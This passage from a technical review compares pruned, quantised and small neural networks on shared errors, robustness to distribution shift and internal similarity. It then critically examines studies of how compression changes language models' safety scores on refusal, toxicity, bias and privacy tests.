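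The pruned models made by Xu and colleagues are stronger and show larger differences. FLAP produced the lowest perplexity on WikiText-2, 8.0 compared with 8.4 for unstructured Wanda. Both models average 72.0% without OpenBookQA, which has inconsistent scores, but FLAP is 8.8 points better on yes-or-no questions about a passage and Wanda is 3.2 points better on hard science questions.

The closest match between a pruned and a small model comes from width pruning. The two models have 4.5 billion weights in the same arrangement, producing each one used the same 250 billion tokens, and their losses on held-out text differ by no more than 0.01. The small model answered 46.2% of the hard science questions correctly and the pruned one 41.8%. On an easier science test, SciQ, the pruned model led by 93.8% to 91.2%. Each gap is a little over twice its sampling error. Given these scores, both models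 must be correct on at least 85% of the SciQ questions, but they could have no correct answers in common on the hard questions.

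## Whether pruned and small models make the same errors and compute in the same way

Accuracy puts only a loose limit on how much two models can disagree. Suppose model A gets a share $e_A$ of the test inputs wrong, model B gets $e_B$ wrong, and a share $s$ is wrong for both. The share that exactly one of them gets right is

$$d = e_A + e_B - 2s.$$

For two classifiers that are each 90% accurate, $d$ can be anything from 0 to 20%. If their errors are independent, it is 18%:

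| Inputs both get wrong | Inputs only one gets right | Jaccard index of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 1 |
| 5% | 10% | 0.33 |
| 1% (independent errors) | 18% | 0.05 |
| 0% | 20% | 0 |

Two networks that differ only in their random starting values also make different predictions on some inputs. Comparing one pruned network with one dense network therefore cannot show how much of the difference in their predictions comes from pruning.

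### Images that pruned networks lose

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, dealt with this by training 30 networks at every sparsity. They flagged an image if the label that most of the pruned networks gave it differed from the label that most of the dense networks gave it. They also tested which classes gained or lost accuracy relative to the overall change. The pruning removed the smallest weights gradually during one ordinary training run, so the pruned networks had no extra training. These are the results for ResNet-50 on the 50,000 ImageNet test images:

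| Compression | Accuracy | Images flagged | Classes affected (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | – | – |
| 30% sparsity | 76.5% | 1,819 | 68 |
| 50% sparsity | 75.9% | 2,193 | 170 |
| 70% sparsity | 75.0% | 3,073 | 372 |
| 90% sparsity | 72.6% | 5,136 | 637 |
| 16-bit weights | 76.7% | 2,019 | 58 |
| 8-bit weights (fixed-point) | 76.5% | 2,093 | 119 |

Storing weights at 16 bits barely changes accuracy, yet it led to more flagged images than 30% pruning did. Most of these are probably images on which the 30 networks were almost evenly split, so a small disturbance changed the majority. About 50 of 1,000 classes would also pass the test for classes by chance at the 5% level. There is little sign of selective damage at 30% sparsity, but a great deal at 90%.

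The flagged images were odd ones. In a study with 85 participants and 1,230 images, people judged 44% of the flagged images to need a fine distinction, such as one between two kinds of crab, compared with 9% of the others. They judged the label wrong or impossible to confirm for 20% of the flagged images and 9% of the others. If the label is wrong, a changed answer need not be a loss. (The paper also says that 16% of images were flagged in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, but its own accuracies rule this out. Networks got about half of the flagged images wrong, which would make 8 points of error, and the total error was about 6.)

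Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, looked at CelebA by group. They trained ResNet-18 to tell whether a person is blond. Blond men make up 0.85% of the training images and blond women 14%. At 95% sparsity, overall accuracy fell only from 94.7% to 93.4%. Their relative changes imply these error rates, in per cent, before and after pruning:

| Group | All errors | Others called blond | Blond people missed |
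|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 2.4 → 3.0 | 0.9 → 1.4 | 63 → 68 |
| Women | 7.2 → 8.9 | 4.1 → 4.4 | 19 → 27 |
| Younger men | 2.3 → 2.5 | 0.8 → 0.9 | 60 → 66 |
| Older men | 2.5 → 3.7 | 1.1 → 2.3 | 67 → 72 |

Only some of the results support the paper's conclusion that pruning harms under-represented groups most. The conclusion holds for older men, for whom errors rose by half, and for the rate at which the network misclassified men as blond. But total errors rose by about a quarter for both men and women, and the share of blond people missed rose more among women. The dense network had already missed most of the blond men, so that share had less room to rise among men.

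Some of the bias that appears after pruning may also depend on how long the networks trained. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) describes a later set of CelebA experiments that trained networks for fairly long, up to 100 epochs, because longer training gave both higher accuracy and less bias.

### When the test images change

Test images usually come from the same source as the training images. Under distribution shift, they differ from the training images, for example because a camera is out of focus or because a classifier trained on photographs is given cartoons. Researchers often imitate this by adding blur, noise or fog to a standard test set. On ImageNet images altered in this way, Hooker's networks at 90% sparsity lost between 8% of the dense networks' accuracy, when brightness was changed, and 40%, when one type of noise was added.

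Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021), in *Lost in Pruning*, asked how far a network can be pruned before its error rises by more than half a percentage point above its parent's. They pruned with learning-rate rewinding. The highest safe sparsity, when they removed individual weights, was:

| Network and dataset | Ordinary test images | Average over altered images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 85% | 67% |
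| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 98% | 81% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 98% | 96% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 86% | 64% |

For ResNet-20, the safe sparsity was almost zero under some kinds of noise. These figures make the damage look larger than it is, because a small rise in error can push a network over the half-point limit. Altering the images raised the pruned ResNet-20's error by up to about 2 points more than it raised the parent's.

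Having too few weights can't be the whole reason pruned networks do worse on altered images. When Liebenwein and colleagues added some kinds of alteration to the training images, the pruned networks regained much of what they had lost, even on alterations left out of training, though these belonged to the same broad families, such as blur and weather. The sparse networks could evidently represent a more robust solution, but training on clean images had not produced it.

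Pruned networks can also do better than dense ones on altered images. In *A Winning Hand*, Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021) applied six pruning methods to five networks at sparsities from 50 to 95%, with five runs of each combination, and tested them on altered CIFAR-10 images. Fine-tuning after pruning and gradual pruning both made the networks less robust than the dense networks, as in Hooker's experiments. Weight rewinding and learning-rate rewinding made them moderately more robust and often slightly more accurate on clean images.

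However, the rewound networks had roughly 15 times the training of the dense baseline, because removing 20% of the remaining weights per round takes about 14 rounds to reach 95% sparsity. On ordinary test images, dense networks trained for as long achieve most of the gain from such pruning. Diffenderfer and colleagues did not include that control, so the extra training may account for the gain in robustness too.

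It cannot explain their other result. Two of the six methods never train the weights. They start with a large network of random weights and use the training images only to choose which to keep. These networks gained the most robustness, sometimes with slightly lower accuracy on clean images. The gain must come from the choice of connections or from using untrained weights, and a small dense model has no obvious equivalent of either.

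*Domain-Aware Pruning* also leaves the weights unchanged, but its weights come from a trained dense parent. The method uses images from several settings to learn which weights to delete, and is tested on images from a setting it has not seen. Averaged over five datasets, accuracy was 65.7% for the parent, 65.9% at 20% and 40% sparsity, 63.8% at 60% and 62.2% at 80%. The average gain was therefore at most 0.2 points, and the effect varied by dataset. At 40% sparsity, accuracy rose by 2.1 points on PACS, which includes cartoons, and fell by 3.1 points on photographs from wildlife cameras. The gain on PACS is uncertain because the paper reports the dense parent's accuracy as 85.7% in one table and 84.4% in another.

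The choice of which weights to delete made a much larger difference at high sparsity. At 80% sparsity on PACS, accuracy was 46.9% when the smallest weights were deleted and 86.0% with the learned choice. Both networks had the same number of weights, and neither was retrained.

The method favours weights that all the training settings push in the same direction, but turning this preference off hardly changed the results at low sparsity, where the average gain appears. Learning which weights to delete is a kind of training on the images, and that may be enough to explain a gain of 0.2 points.

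Put side by side, the results do not follow sparsity:

| Study and method | Extra training of the weights | Accuracy under shift, compared with the dense network |
|---|---|---|
| Hooker and colleagues, gradual pruning | None | Worse |
| Diffenderfer and colleagues, gradual pruning or fine-tuning | Little or none | Worse |
| Diffenderfer and colleagues, rewinding | A nearly full run per round | Moderately better |
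| Diffenderfer and colleagues, choosing among random weights | Weights never trained | Better, often by the most |
| Liebenwein and colleagues, rewinding | A full run per round | Worse, by an amount that depends on the network |
| *Domain-Aware Pruning* | None | Slightly better up to 40% sparsity, then worse |

Retraining and the choice of weights seem to matter most, but they don't explain all the results, because two groups used rewinding on similar images and reached opposite conclusions. Diffenderfer and colleagues suggest that the parent must be large enough for the task, and that pruning did more harm in Liebenwein's smaller networks. This is plausible, but VGG-16 and the wide ResNet could both lose 98% of their weights and still perform well on ordinary images, while only the wide ResNet could lose nearly as many and still perform well on altered ones. The groups also measured different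 things, and a network can improve on average over 15 kinds of alteration but get worse on a few of them.

### How closely pruned networks follow their parents

Liebenwein and colleagues also tested whether a pruned network makes decisions in the same way as its parent. For 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, they blanked out the least useful pixels one at a time until only the 10% that mattered most to a given network remained. They then gave the reduced images to other networks. Pruned ResNet-20s still assigned high confidence to the correct class when given only their parent's pixels, and the parent also did well with theirs. A separately trained dense network did not do well with these pixels. The similarity between pruned networks and their parent disappeared at 98% sparsity, where accuracy had already fallen.

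With random noise added to the images, the pruned networks' labels again matched the parent's more often than the second dense network's did. So a pruned network behaves more like its parent than one would expect if the two had only learned the same task, though the match weakens as more weights are removed.

*Understanding Generalization, Robustness, and Interpretability in Low-Capacity Neural Networks* reports the same kind of similarity in a network with 24 hidden neurons that tells 4s from 9s. After pruning removed 95% of its weights, a map of the pixels that most affected its answer looked much the same and still emphasised the same pen strokes. This is weak evidence because it rests on a visual judgement of a few images.

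The same experiments allow a rough comparison with small models, which the paper does not make. The 24-neuron network has 18,840 weights, leaving out biases, so about 940 remain at 95% sparsity. A dense network of this design needs 785 weights for every hidden neuron, and those with fewer than 12 neurons did clearly worse on this task. The pruned network therefore did better than dense networks with several times as many weights, so the two kinds of network are not alike at equal size. One likely reason is that a dense network has weights for every pixel, including those at the edges of the image, which are nearly always blank, whereas a pruned network can keep only the weights for pixels where pen strokes appear.

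### Measuring similarity between internal signals

Two networks can use the same pixels but process them differently. To compare their processing, researchers need a score that works even when the networks have different numbers of neurons, or the same neurons in a different order. A common choice is centred kernel alignment (CKA). One feeds the same inputs to both networks and records the signals in one layer of each, with a row for every input and a column for every neuron. After subtracting each column's mean, call the tables $X$ and $Y$. The linear version of the score is

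$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\;\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. It is high when inputs that look alike to one layer also look alike to the other. If each layer has a single neuron, CKA is simply the squared correlation between the two neurons.

That simple case shows the first weakness, which is that one unusual input can make two unrelated neurons look similar. Suppose two neurons' signals are uncorrelated on 99 of 100 inputs, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and both equal 20 on the last input. Their correlation over all 100 inputs is then $396/495 = 0.8$, and CKA is 0.64.

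CKA can also miss an important difference. Suppose two layers share one signal with a variance of 100, and each also has a private signal with a variance of 1, unrelated to the other's. Their CKA is $10{,}000/10{,}001$, or 0.9999. If the next layer of each network amplifies the private signal, the networks can give quite different answers. The private signal could encode a rare but important distinction, such as whether a request is harmful. CKA is also close to 1 even for random signals if the layers have far more neurons than there are test inputs.

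*Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2021) used CKA to compare wide, narrow, deep and shallow ResNets. Many layers were similar across networks of different widths. But networks that were very large for their training set developed long runs of nearly identical layers, and the signals in these runs differed from one trained network to another. Wide and deep networks with similar accuracy made different errors across classes. All of these networks were dense, so the results are evidence about the effect of size but not of pruning.

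### Circuits

A circuit is a set of neurons and connections that do one job inside a network. Some evidence about sparse circuits comes from grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but starts to generalise only much later. *A Tale of Two Circuits* (Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla, 2023) studied grokking in small networks that had to report whether an odd number of a few particular input bits were 1, ignoring the other bits. Before the networks began to generalise, a dense subnetwork that generalised poorly dominated their answers. Then a few neurons grew quickly in norm while the rest slowly shrank, and the sparse subnetwork of growing neurons became dominant.

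This supports the idea that pruning can uncover a part of the network that already performs the task, at least when the task has a simple rule. The network generalised with its other weights still in place. This does not show whether a network built with only those few neurons would have learned the rule, and the winning-ticket experiments, in which starting values mattered a good deal, give some reason to doubt it.

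Gao and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained language models with most weights held at zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. For each of several simple, hand-made tasks, they then pruned away the parts of the model that the task did not need. The remaining circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those they found in dense models with similar loss. Models with similar loss can evidently be organised very differently inside. But these sparse models were sparse from the start of training, not pruned from dense ones, and they were compared with dense models of similar loss, not with the same number of weights.

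### The missing comparison

None of these studies runs a pruned model and a small model of equal size on the same test inputs and counts their shared errors, and none traces the same circuit in both. Jin and colleagues made the closest comparison, finding that pruning and narrowing affect similar groups of training examples when labels are wrong.

Comparing pruned models with their parents does not establish how similar pruned models are to small ones. Suppose a pruned model's answers differ from its parent's on 5% of inputs, and a small model's answers differ from that same parent's on 8%. The pruned and small models could then differ from each other on as few as 3% of inputs or as many as 13%. A pruned model also starts from its parent's weights, so it should resemble the parent whatever the reason it generalises well. A small model without those inherited weights could reach the same accuracy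 while making different errors.

A direct test would need several pruned and several small models, matched in size and training, so that researchers don't mistake chance differences between runs for an effect of pruning.

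## How pruning, quantisation and small size change safety test results

A language model usually learns to decline harmful requests in a separate stage, after it has learned to predict text. A finished chat model that is pruned or quantised loses weights or precision after this safety training, while a small model is trained for safety at its final size. Two models with the same number of weights can therefore behave differently on safety tests for reasons unrelated to their size.

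The tests measure several behaviours:

- Refusal tests measure the model's refusal rate on harmful requests.
- Toxicity tests measure how insulting or hateful the model's text is.
- Social bias tests check whether answers rely on stereotypes. A question might mention an old man and a young man and ask which of them forgot his keys, when nothing in the text gives the answer.
- Truthfulness tests check whether the model's claims are correct.
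- Privacy tests check whether the model reveals personal details, such as an email address from its training data.

### Why the comparison needs three models

Suppose a parent model refuses 95% of harmful requests and its pruned version refuses 80%. The pruned model may have too few weights left to recognise as many harmful requests, or the pruning may have broken something that a model of that size could easily do. One way to tell is to test a small model with the same number of weights as the pruned one and the same safety training. If the small model also refuses about 80%, size is a plausible cause. If it refuses 95%, the pruned model had enough weights and something else caused the drop.

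The comparison also needs the parent model. If the pruned and small models both refuse 80% of the time, the safety training may have been weak. The parent would then also refuse about 80% of the time, and pruning would not have changed the refusal rate.

Researchers can give a pruned model and a small model the same safety training in two ways. They can train the small model and the pruned model's parent on the same safety examples and then prune the parent, which tests how much of the training survives pruning. Or they can prune the parent first and then give both models the safety training, which tests whether they can learn the behaviour equally well. Only the second design treats the two models alike, because both get the safety training at their final size.

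### Three routes to a 7-billion-weight model

Hong, Duan and colleagues (2024) came close to this design in *Decoding Compressed Trust*, using models that are now several generations old. They started from three parent models, each with 13 billion weights. Llama 2 Chat had been trained to follow instructions and then trained further based on human feedback. Vicuna had only the instruction training, and the base version of Llama 2 had neither.

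They compared each parent model with three kinds of replacement that take up about as much memory as 7 billion weights at 16 bits. The first was the separately trained 7-billion-weight model from the same family. The second was the parent rounded to 8 bits with AWQ or GPTQ. The third was the parent with two of every four weights set to zero, chosen by magnitude, SparseGPT or Wanda. The compressed models were not trained further.

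The tables show the change in score from the parent model. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better. The first row is a general knowledge test, and the next three measure robustness to altered wording, unfamiliar styles and topics, and misleading examples in the prompt.

For Llama 2 Chat:

| Test | Small model | AWQ, 8-bit | GPTQ, 8-bit | Magnitude | SparseGPT | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
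| Knowledge | −6.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −19.2 | −13.3 | −17.9 |
| Altered wording | +9.1 | 0.0 | −0.3 | +9.0 | +3.1 | +2.4 |
| Unfamiliar inputs | +8.4 | 0.0 | +0.7 | −7.5 | −7.9 | −14.3 |
| Misleading examples | −9.4 | −0.1 | +0.8 | −14.3 | −16.8 | −16.4 |
| Ethics | −5.5 | −0.8 | −0.4 | −40.2 | −14.8 | −31.8 |
| Fairness | +6.1 | −0.2 | +2.6 | −2.7 | +1.4 | +6.2 |
| Toxicity | −1.1 | +0.2 | +0.1 | −31.6 | −10.2 | −31.7 |
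| Privacy | +3.3 | +0.6 | −0.1 | −6.3 | −7.2 | −14.7 |
| Stereotypes | −7.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −22.3 | −10.6 | −5.0 |

For base Llama 2:

| Test | Small model | AWQ, 8-bit | GPTQ, 8-bit | Magnitude | SparseGPT | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | −9.8 | +0.2 | +0.1 | −25.8 | −18.1 | −21.0 |
| Altered wording | −34.0 | +0.2 | +0.3 | −2.6 | +3.2 | −1.8 |
| Unfamiliar inputs | −10.6 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −28.7 | −17.3 | −27.6 |
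| Misleading examples | −16.1 | +0.2 | +0.3 | +9.3 | +9.0 | +6.6 |
| Ethics | −31.6 | 0.0 | −0.1 | −22.9 | −13.0 | −17.8 |
| Fairness | +11.8 | −0.5 | −2.0 | +3.1 | −0.2 | −4.4 |
| Toxicity | +16.0 | 0.0 | −0.1 | −4.2 | +4.4 | +3.4 |
| Privacy | +23.0 | +1.8 | −0.4 | +10.1 | +5.3 | +3.9 |
| Stereotypes | +52.3 | −0.7 | −0.3 | +25.7 | +3.7 | +39.7 |

For Vicuna:

| Test | Small model | AWQ, 8-bit | GPTQ, 8-bit | Magnitude | SparseGPT | Wanda |
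|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | −4.9 | −0.1 | 0.0 | −21.8 | −15.2 | −19.0 |
| Altered wording | +8.7 | −0.2 | +0.2 | +7.4 | +13.6 | +16.5 |
| Unfamiliar inputs | −2.6 | +0.2 | +0.2 | −5.3 | −5.2 | −10.3 |
| Misleading examples | +0.7 | +0.2 | −1.7 | −0.1 | −24.0 | −23.0 |
| Ethics | +6.0 | +0.5 | +1.1 | −9.2 | +18.2 | +22.3 |
| Fairness | +7.4 | +1.4 | +0.7 | +22.3 | +22.6 | +28.1 |
| Toxicity | −1.1 | −0.1 | +20.1 | +10.2 | +9.3 | +12.4 |
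| Privacy | −4.6 | −0.8 | −1.4 | −14.2 | −13.6 | −10.5 |
| Stereotypes | −7.3 | −0.7 | −0.3 | +13.3 | −29.3 | −38.0 |

Quantising to 8 bits changed very little. Excluding the knowledge test, 47 of the 48 changes were 2.6 points or less. The exception was Vicuna's toxicity score, which GPTQ raised by 20.1 points.

Across the eight other tests, three parents and three pruning methods, the pruned model's score moved in the same direction as the small model's in 50 of 72 comparisons. This is little evidence that pruned and small models change together, because about 48 matches would be expected if their scores were unrelated. If the parent, the pruned model and the small model had unrelated scores drawn from the same range, the parent's would be the highest or lowest two times out of three, and in those cases the other two would both be below it or both above it.

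The pruned models did not especially resemble the small model in the size of the changes either. On average, a pruned model's score differed by 15.0 points from the small model's and by 13.5 points from its parent's.

The small and pruned models differ most clearly in toxicity when the parent is Llama 2 Chat, which had the most thorough safety training of the parents. The small model scored 1.1 points lower than the parent, while the pruned models scored 10 to 32 points lower. A model with about 7 billion weights can evidently score close to the parent if it gets its safety training at that size, so a shortage of weights is a poor explanation for the pruned models' toxicity. The damage may have come from removing weights without repairing the model afterwards. That would also explain why the pruned models lost 13 to 26 points of knowledge and the small ones only 5 to 10.

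Some differences between the small models and their parents also have little to do with size. The 13-billion-weight Llama 2 Chat did badly on part of the test with unfamiliar inputs, mainly because it tended not to put its answer first and the scoring program cut the response short. This probably explains some of the small model's 8.4-point advantage. Hong and colleagues state that the larger models were consistently better on ethics and misleading examples, but the smaller Vicuna scored higher on both.

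Quantising Llama 2 Chat further had less regular effects. At 4 bits, its ethics score rose from 54.1 to 76.3 with GPTQ and to 62.8 with AWQ, but the gain disappeared at 3 bits. With 3-bit GPTQ, the toxicity score fell by about 50 points, although the knowledge score fell by only about 8. With 3-bit AWQ, most scores stayed within 5 points of the parent's. Changing the sample of text used to set the rounding could also move the 4-bit GPTQ model's scores for fairness, ethics and misleading examples by more than 5 points. Among the pruning results, only those for SparseGPT are averaged over several such samples.

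*Beyond Perplexity* (Xu, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) also found that pruning and quantisation had different effects. Quantisation mostly preserved a model's biases, while pruning quickly made them worse. Compression sometimes reduced the toxic or biased text that a model wrote but increased the biased choices it made when classifying or answering. The effects of compression also differed between social groups.

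### Bias after pruning to equal sparsity

If the number of remaining weights determined a model's safety, different pruning methods would have similar effects at the same sparsity. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (Rath and Maliakkal, May 2026) tested this by pruning three chat models at random, by magnitude and with Wanda, removing 10, 30, 50 or 70% of the weights in the main layers.

Their test has 12,148 questions from the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), on age, gender, race, religion and social class. Each question has three possible answers, which are two people or groups and "unknown". The text never gives enough information to choose between the two, so "unknown" is always correct. Every model answered every question five times. These are the shares of stereotypical answers at 50% sparsity, averaged over the five topics:

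| Model | Dense | Wanda | Magnitude | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2, 9 billion weights | 6.5% | 6.5% | 6.2% | 33% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 28% | 52% | 41% | 33% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 3.8 billion | 15% | 14% | 34% | 32% |

In each row, the models after the dense column are the same size, but their scores differ widely. Pruning Phi with Wanda left its number of stereotypical answers about the same, while magnitude pruning more than doubled it. The model family also matters, since neither method affected Gemma and both affected Mistral.

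After random pruning, all three models had a perplexity of at least 97,000, so they could no longer predict text. A model that picks one of three answers at random gives the stereotypical one 33% of the time. The scoring program can produce this rate from nonsense, because it accepts the first valid letter in the output if it finds no clear answer.

Guessing also explains much of the paper's main finding about heavy pruning. After Wanda had removed 70% of the weights, between 47 and 59% of the questions that had never received a stereotypical answer got at least one. The full set of answers gives a different picture (the last figure in each cell comes from subtracting the other two from 100):

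| Model | Dense: stereotype, unknown, other group | 70% sparsity: stereotype, unknown, other group |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 | 6.5, 92.9, 0.6% | 33.2, 33.7, 33.1% |
| Mistral | 28.2, 60.5, 11.3% | 40.5, 26.5, 33.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 14.9, 79.8, 5.3% | 38.1, 27.0, 34.9% |

At this sparsity, Gemma's answers look like random guesses. Guessing among the three options would produce a stereotypical answer at least once in five tries on 87% of questions if the model guessed afresh each time ($1-(2/3)^5 \approx 0.87$), and on 33% if it repeated its first guess. The reported 47 to 59% falls between these values, so it is weak evidence of new stereotypes. It does show that the models had mostly stopped choosing "unknown", the correct answer.

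Mistral's result at 50% sparsity is harder to dismiss. The model's perplexity rose only from 4.37 to 4.52, and it gave stereotypical answers 52% of the time, far more often than guessing would. Rath and Maliakkal report that "unknown" answers became rarer at every step, so at 50% sparsity they must still have made up at least 26.5% of answers. That leaves at most 22% for the other group, so the model picked the stereotypical answer at least 2.4 times as often as the other group. The dense model's ratio was 2.5. Pruning may therefore have made Mistral more willing to name someone without changing its preference for the stereotype.

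### Bias after quantisation

Quantisation can also make a model more biased, although it removes no weights. In *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026), Rath and Maliakkal gave the same 12,148 questions to Mistral, Phi-3.5-mini and the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 at 16 bits and at four lower precisions. The average share of stereotypical answers rose from 17.5% to 24.2% at 3 bits, and the share of "unknown" answers fell from 76.4% to 63.1%.

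Because Mistral and Phi are in both studies, the two forms of compression can be compared on the same models. The table shows the share of questions that had no stereotypical answer in the parent's five attempts but at least one in the compressed model's:

| Compression | Mistral | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| 4-bit | 5.6% | 3.4% |
| 3-bit | 17.7% | 21.1% |
| Wanda, 10% sparsity | 0.8% | 1.1% |
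| Wanda, 30% | 6.7% | 6.0% |
| Wanda, 50% | 41.1% | 7.9% |
| Wanda, 70% | 55.0% | 47.8% |

Quantising Phi to 3 bits affects it more than pruning it to 50% sparsity, even though quantisation keeps all its weights and pruning removes half. For Mistral, pruning has the larger effect. Rath and Maliakkal's data do not support their claim that pruning is categorically riskier than quantisation, because they compared results at 70% sparsity with another group's quantisation results, which came from different models and tests.

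The measure can also exaggerate a change, because a question that starts with no stereotypical answers can only gain them. Questions that the 16-bit models had nearly always answered stereotypically moved the other way at 3 bits, from an average of 96% stereotypical answers to 71%. Quantisation seems to have shifted the models' answers in both directions, and bias rose overall because far more questions started with no stereotypical answers. Some answers would change even if the parent model answered the same questions again, but the 8-bit results suggest that this happens on less than 1% of questions, so the 4-bit results are probably real effects.

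Qwen is about the same size as Mistral, but at 3 bits its answers changed on only 6.0% of the questions it had previously answered without bias, a third of Mistral's share. The two studies are not independent evidence, because the same two researchers ran both, using the same questions and much the same procedure. They work at Meta but did this research in a personal capacity, and they tested other companies' models.

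Neither paper measured truthfulness, but Rath and Maliakkal cite earlier experiments in which Llama 2 Chat made noticeably more false statements when quantised to 4 bits and hardly any more at 8 bits.

### Refusals in models for phones and other small devices

In *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, Li, Huang and colleagues (October 2026) tested the refusals of six chat models that were either meant to run on local devices or widely used as benchmarks. They gave each model 100 harmful requests at 16, 8 and 4 bits, and after magnitude pruning had removed 10% or 20% of its weights.

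They report how often compression changed a refusal into an answer or the reverse, and how often a refusal was lost. If both rates are out of all 100 requests, as their whole-number values suggest, subtracting one from the other gives the number of new refusals. Each cell shows refusals lost, then refusals gained:

| Model | 8-bit | 4-bit | 10% sparsity | 20% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2, 1 billion weights | 2, 10 | 5, 16 | 9, 11 | 14, 10 |
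| Gemma-2, 2 billion | 1, 1 | 4, 1 | 0, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 3.8 billion | 8, 4 | 10, 12 | 9, 9 | 10, 12 |
| Qwen-2.5, 7 billion | 1, 3 | 4, 4 | 2, 2 | 7, 2 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 6, 2 | 9, 9 | 7, 7 | 7, 5 |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 1, 4 | 2, 4 | 1, 3 | 4, 7 |

Compression changes which requests a model refuses, but there is little sign that it lowers the overall refusal rate. Across all 24 compressed models, 125 refusals disappeared and 145 new ones appeared. The refusal rate rose in 12 models, fell in 6 and stayed the same in 6. Li and colleagues nevertheless conclude that compression systematically weakens safety behaviour. Compression could still be harmful, because a lost refusal of a dangerous request may matter more than a new refusal of a milder one.

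The paper also concludes that compression damages larger models less. The three smaller models lost 6.2 refusals on average and the three larger ones 4.3, but this difference depends heavily on which models the researchers chose. Gemma, with 2 billion weights, lost 7 refusals across its four compressed versions, while Mistral, with 7 billion, lost 29. The smaller Llama model lost more refusals than the larger one after pruning. At 4 bits, its 5 lost refusals are hard to distinguish from the larger model's 2, because with 100 requests the margin of error on a count of 5 runs from about 2 to 11.

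The method of detecting refusals adds further doubt. The program counted an answer as a refusal if it contained words such as "sorry", "illegal" or "dangerous", so it would count harmful instructions that began with a legal warning as a refusal. The models could write at most 64 tokens, which may be too few to show whether an answer would help someone do harm.

### Incoherent answers

A badly damaged model can get a good safety score because its text makes no sense. Rath and Maliakkal suggest that pruning sometimes reduces toxic output probably because it lowers text quality in general. Text has to be fairly coherent to be insulting, so the reductions in *Beyond Perplexity* may not mean that the compressed models had become safer.

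Scoring rules add to the problem. Hong and colleagues treated an answer outside the expected set as a refusal, though they note that the model may simply not have understood the question. They counted refusals as safe in the privacy test, as correct in the ethics test when the action was immoral, and as fair in the fairness test. An 8-bit version of Llama 2 Chat seemed fairer in part of that last test because it declined to answer more than half the questions. A meaningless answer would have these effects:

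| Test | Effect of a meaningless answer |
|---|---|
| Toxicity | Probably counts as safe |
| Privacy, fairness and immoral actions (Hong and colleagues) | Counts as safe |
| Altered wording (Hong and colleagues) | Counts as an error |
| Bias questions (Rath and Maliakkal) | Left out, or counted as the first valid letter |
| Refusals (Li and colleagues) | Counts as answering a harmful request, unless a refusal word appears |

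Incoherence can therefore push safety scores in either direction, and a study that combines several tests may average these errors together. In a toxicity test, incoherence can only make a model look less toxic. It cannot explain why the pruned Llama 2 Chat models became more toxic, even though they had lost much of their general ability. Vicuna's better toxicity scores after pruning are less reliable, because its knowledge scores also fell by 15 to 22 points.

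A damaged model can also stay fluent but stop following instructions. On a conversation test that GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10, Llama 2 Chat's score fell from 7.00 to 2.89 when GPTQ rounded its weights to 3 bits. This version ignored an instruction to avoid toxic content and answered about 80% of the toxic prompts, compared with 10 to 60% for the versions at higher precision. With AWQ at 3 bits, the model scored 6.42 and its toxicity did not get much worse.

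### Released small models as a comparison

The small models in these studies were released by companies and differ from larger models in more than size. Phi-3.5-mini, for example, has a different developer, training data and safety training from Mistral and Gemma. Rath and Maliakkal acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of its size from that of its design. Even within one family, the 7-billion-weight version of base Llama 2 scored 52 points higher on stereotypes than the 13-billion-weight version. For Llama 2 Chat, the larger version scored higher, by less than 8 points. Hong and colleagues take such differences as a hint that safety training makes behaviour more consistent across sizes.

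A released small model may itself be compressed, like the Ministral models described earlier. It could then resemble a pruned model because both inherited weights from a larger parent. If its developers used distillation, it may also have picked up its teacher's biases.

With those cautions, the pruning study includes models of roughly equal size. At 50% sparsity, Mistral and Gemma each have between 3.5 and 5 billion non-zero weights, compared with 3.8 billion in the dense Phi. Mistral gave stereotypical answers 52% of the time, Gemma 6.5% and Phi 15%. Pruning moved Mistral's score further from Phi's and left Gemma's unchanged, so it brought neither model closer to the small model's score.

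Two broader studies report similar results. *Decomposed Trust* (2025) examines low-rank compression, which replaces a large table of weights with the product of two smaller ones, and finds that its effects on privacy, fairness and ethics depend on the model's size. *UniComp* (2026) compares pruning, quantisation and distillation, and concludes that safety, privacy and fairness can get worse unpredictably even when a compressed model still does well on ability tests.

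The number of remaining weights does not determine a model's safety scores, because models with the same number can differ by 30 points or more. These data cannot show whether pruned and small models would behave alike under equal conditions, because the pruned models tested by Hong's group, by Rath and Maliakkal and by Li's group were not retrained, while the small models were fully trained at their final size. In the experiments on matched sizes, retraining greatly narrowed the accuracy gap between pruned and dense language models. It might do the same for safety, especially if it included new safety training.

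## Whether quality scores or the parent's results predict a compressed model's safety

A developer can measure a compressed model's perplexity, or its accuracy on ordinary questions, fairly quickly. Refusal tests take longer because a person or another model has to judge every answer. A developer might therefore use a quality score as a proxy for safety, assuming that if quality has held up, safety has too. Researchers can test this assumption by measuring both on the same compressed models.

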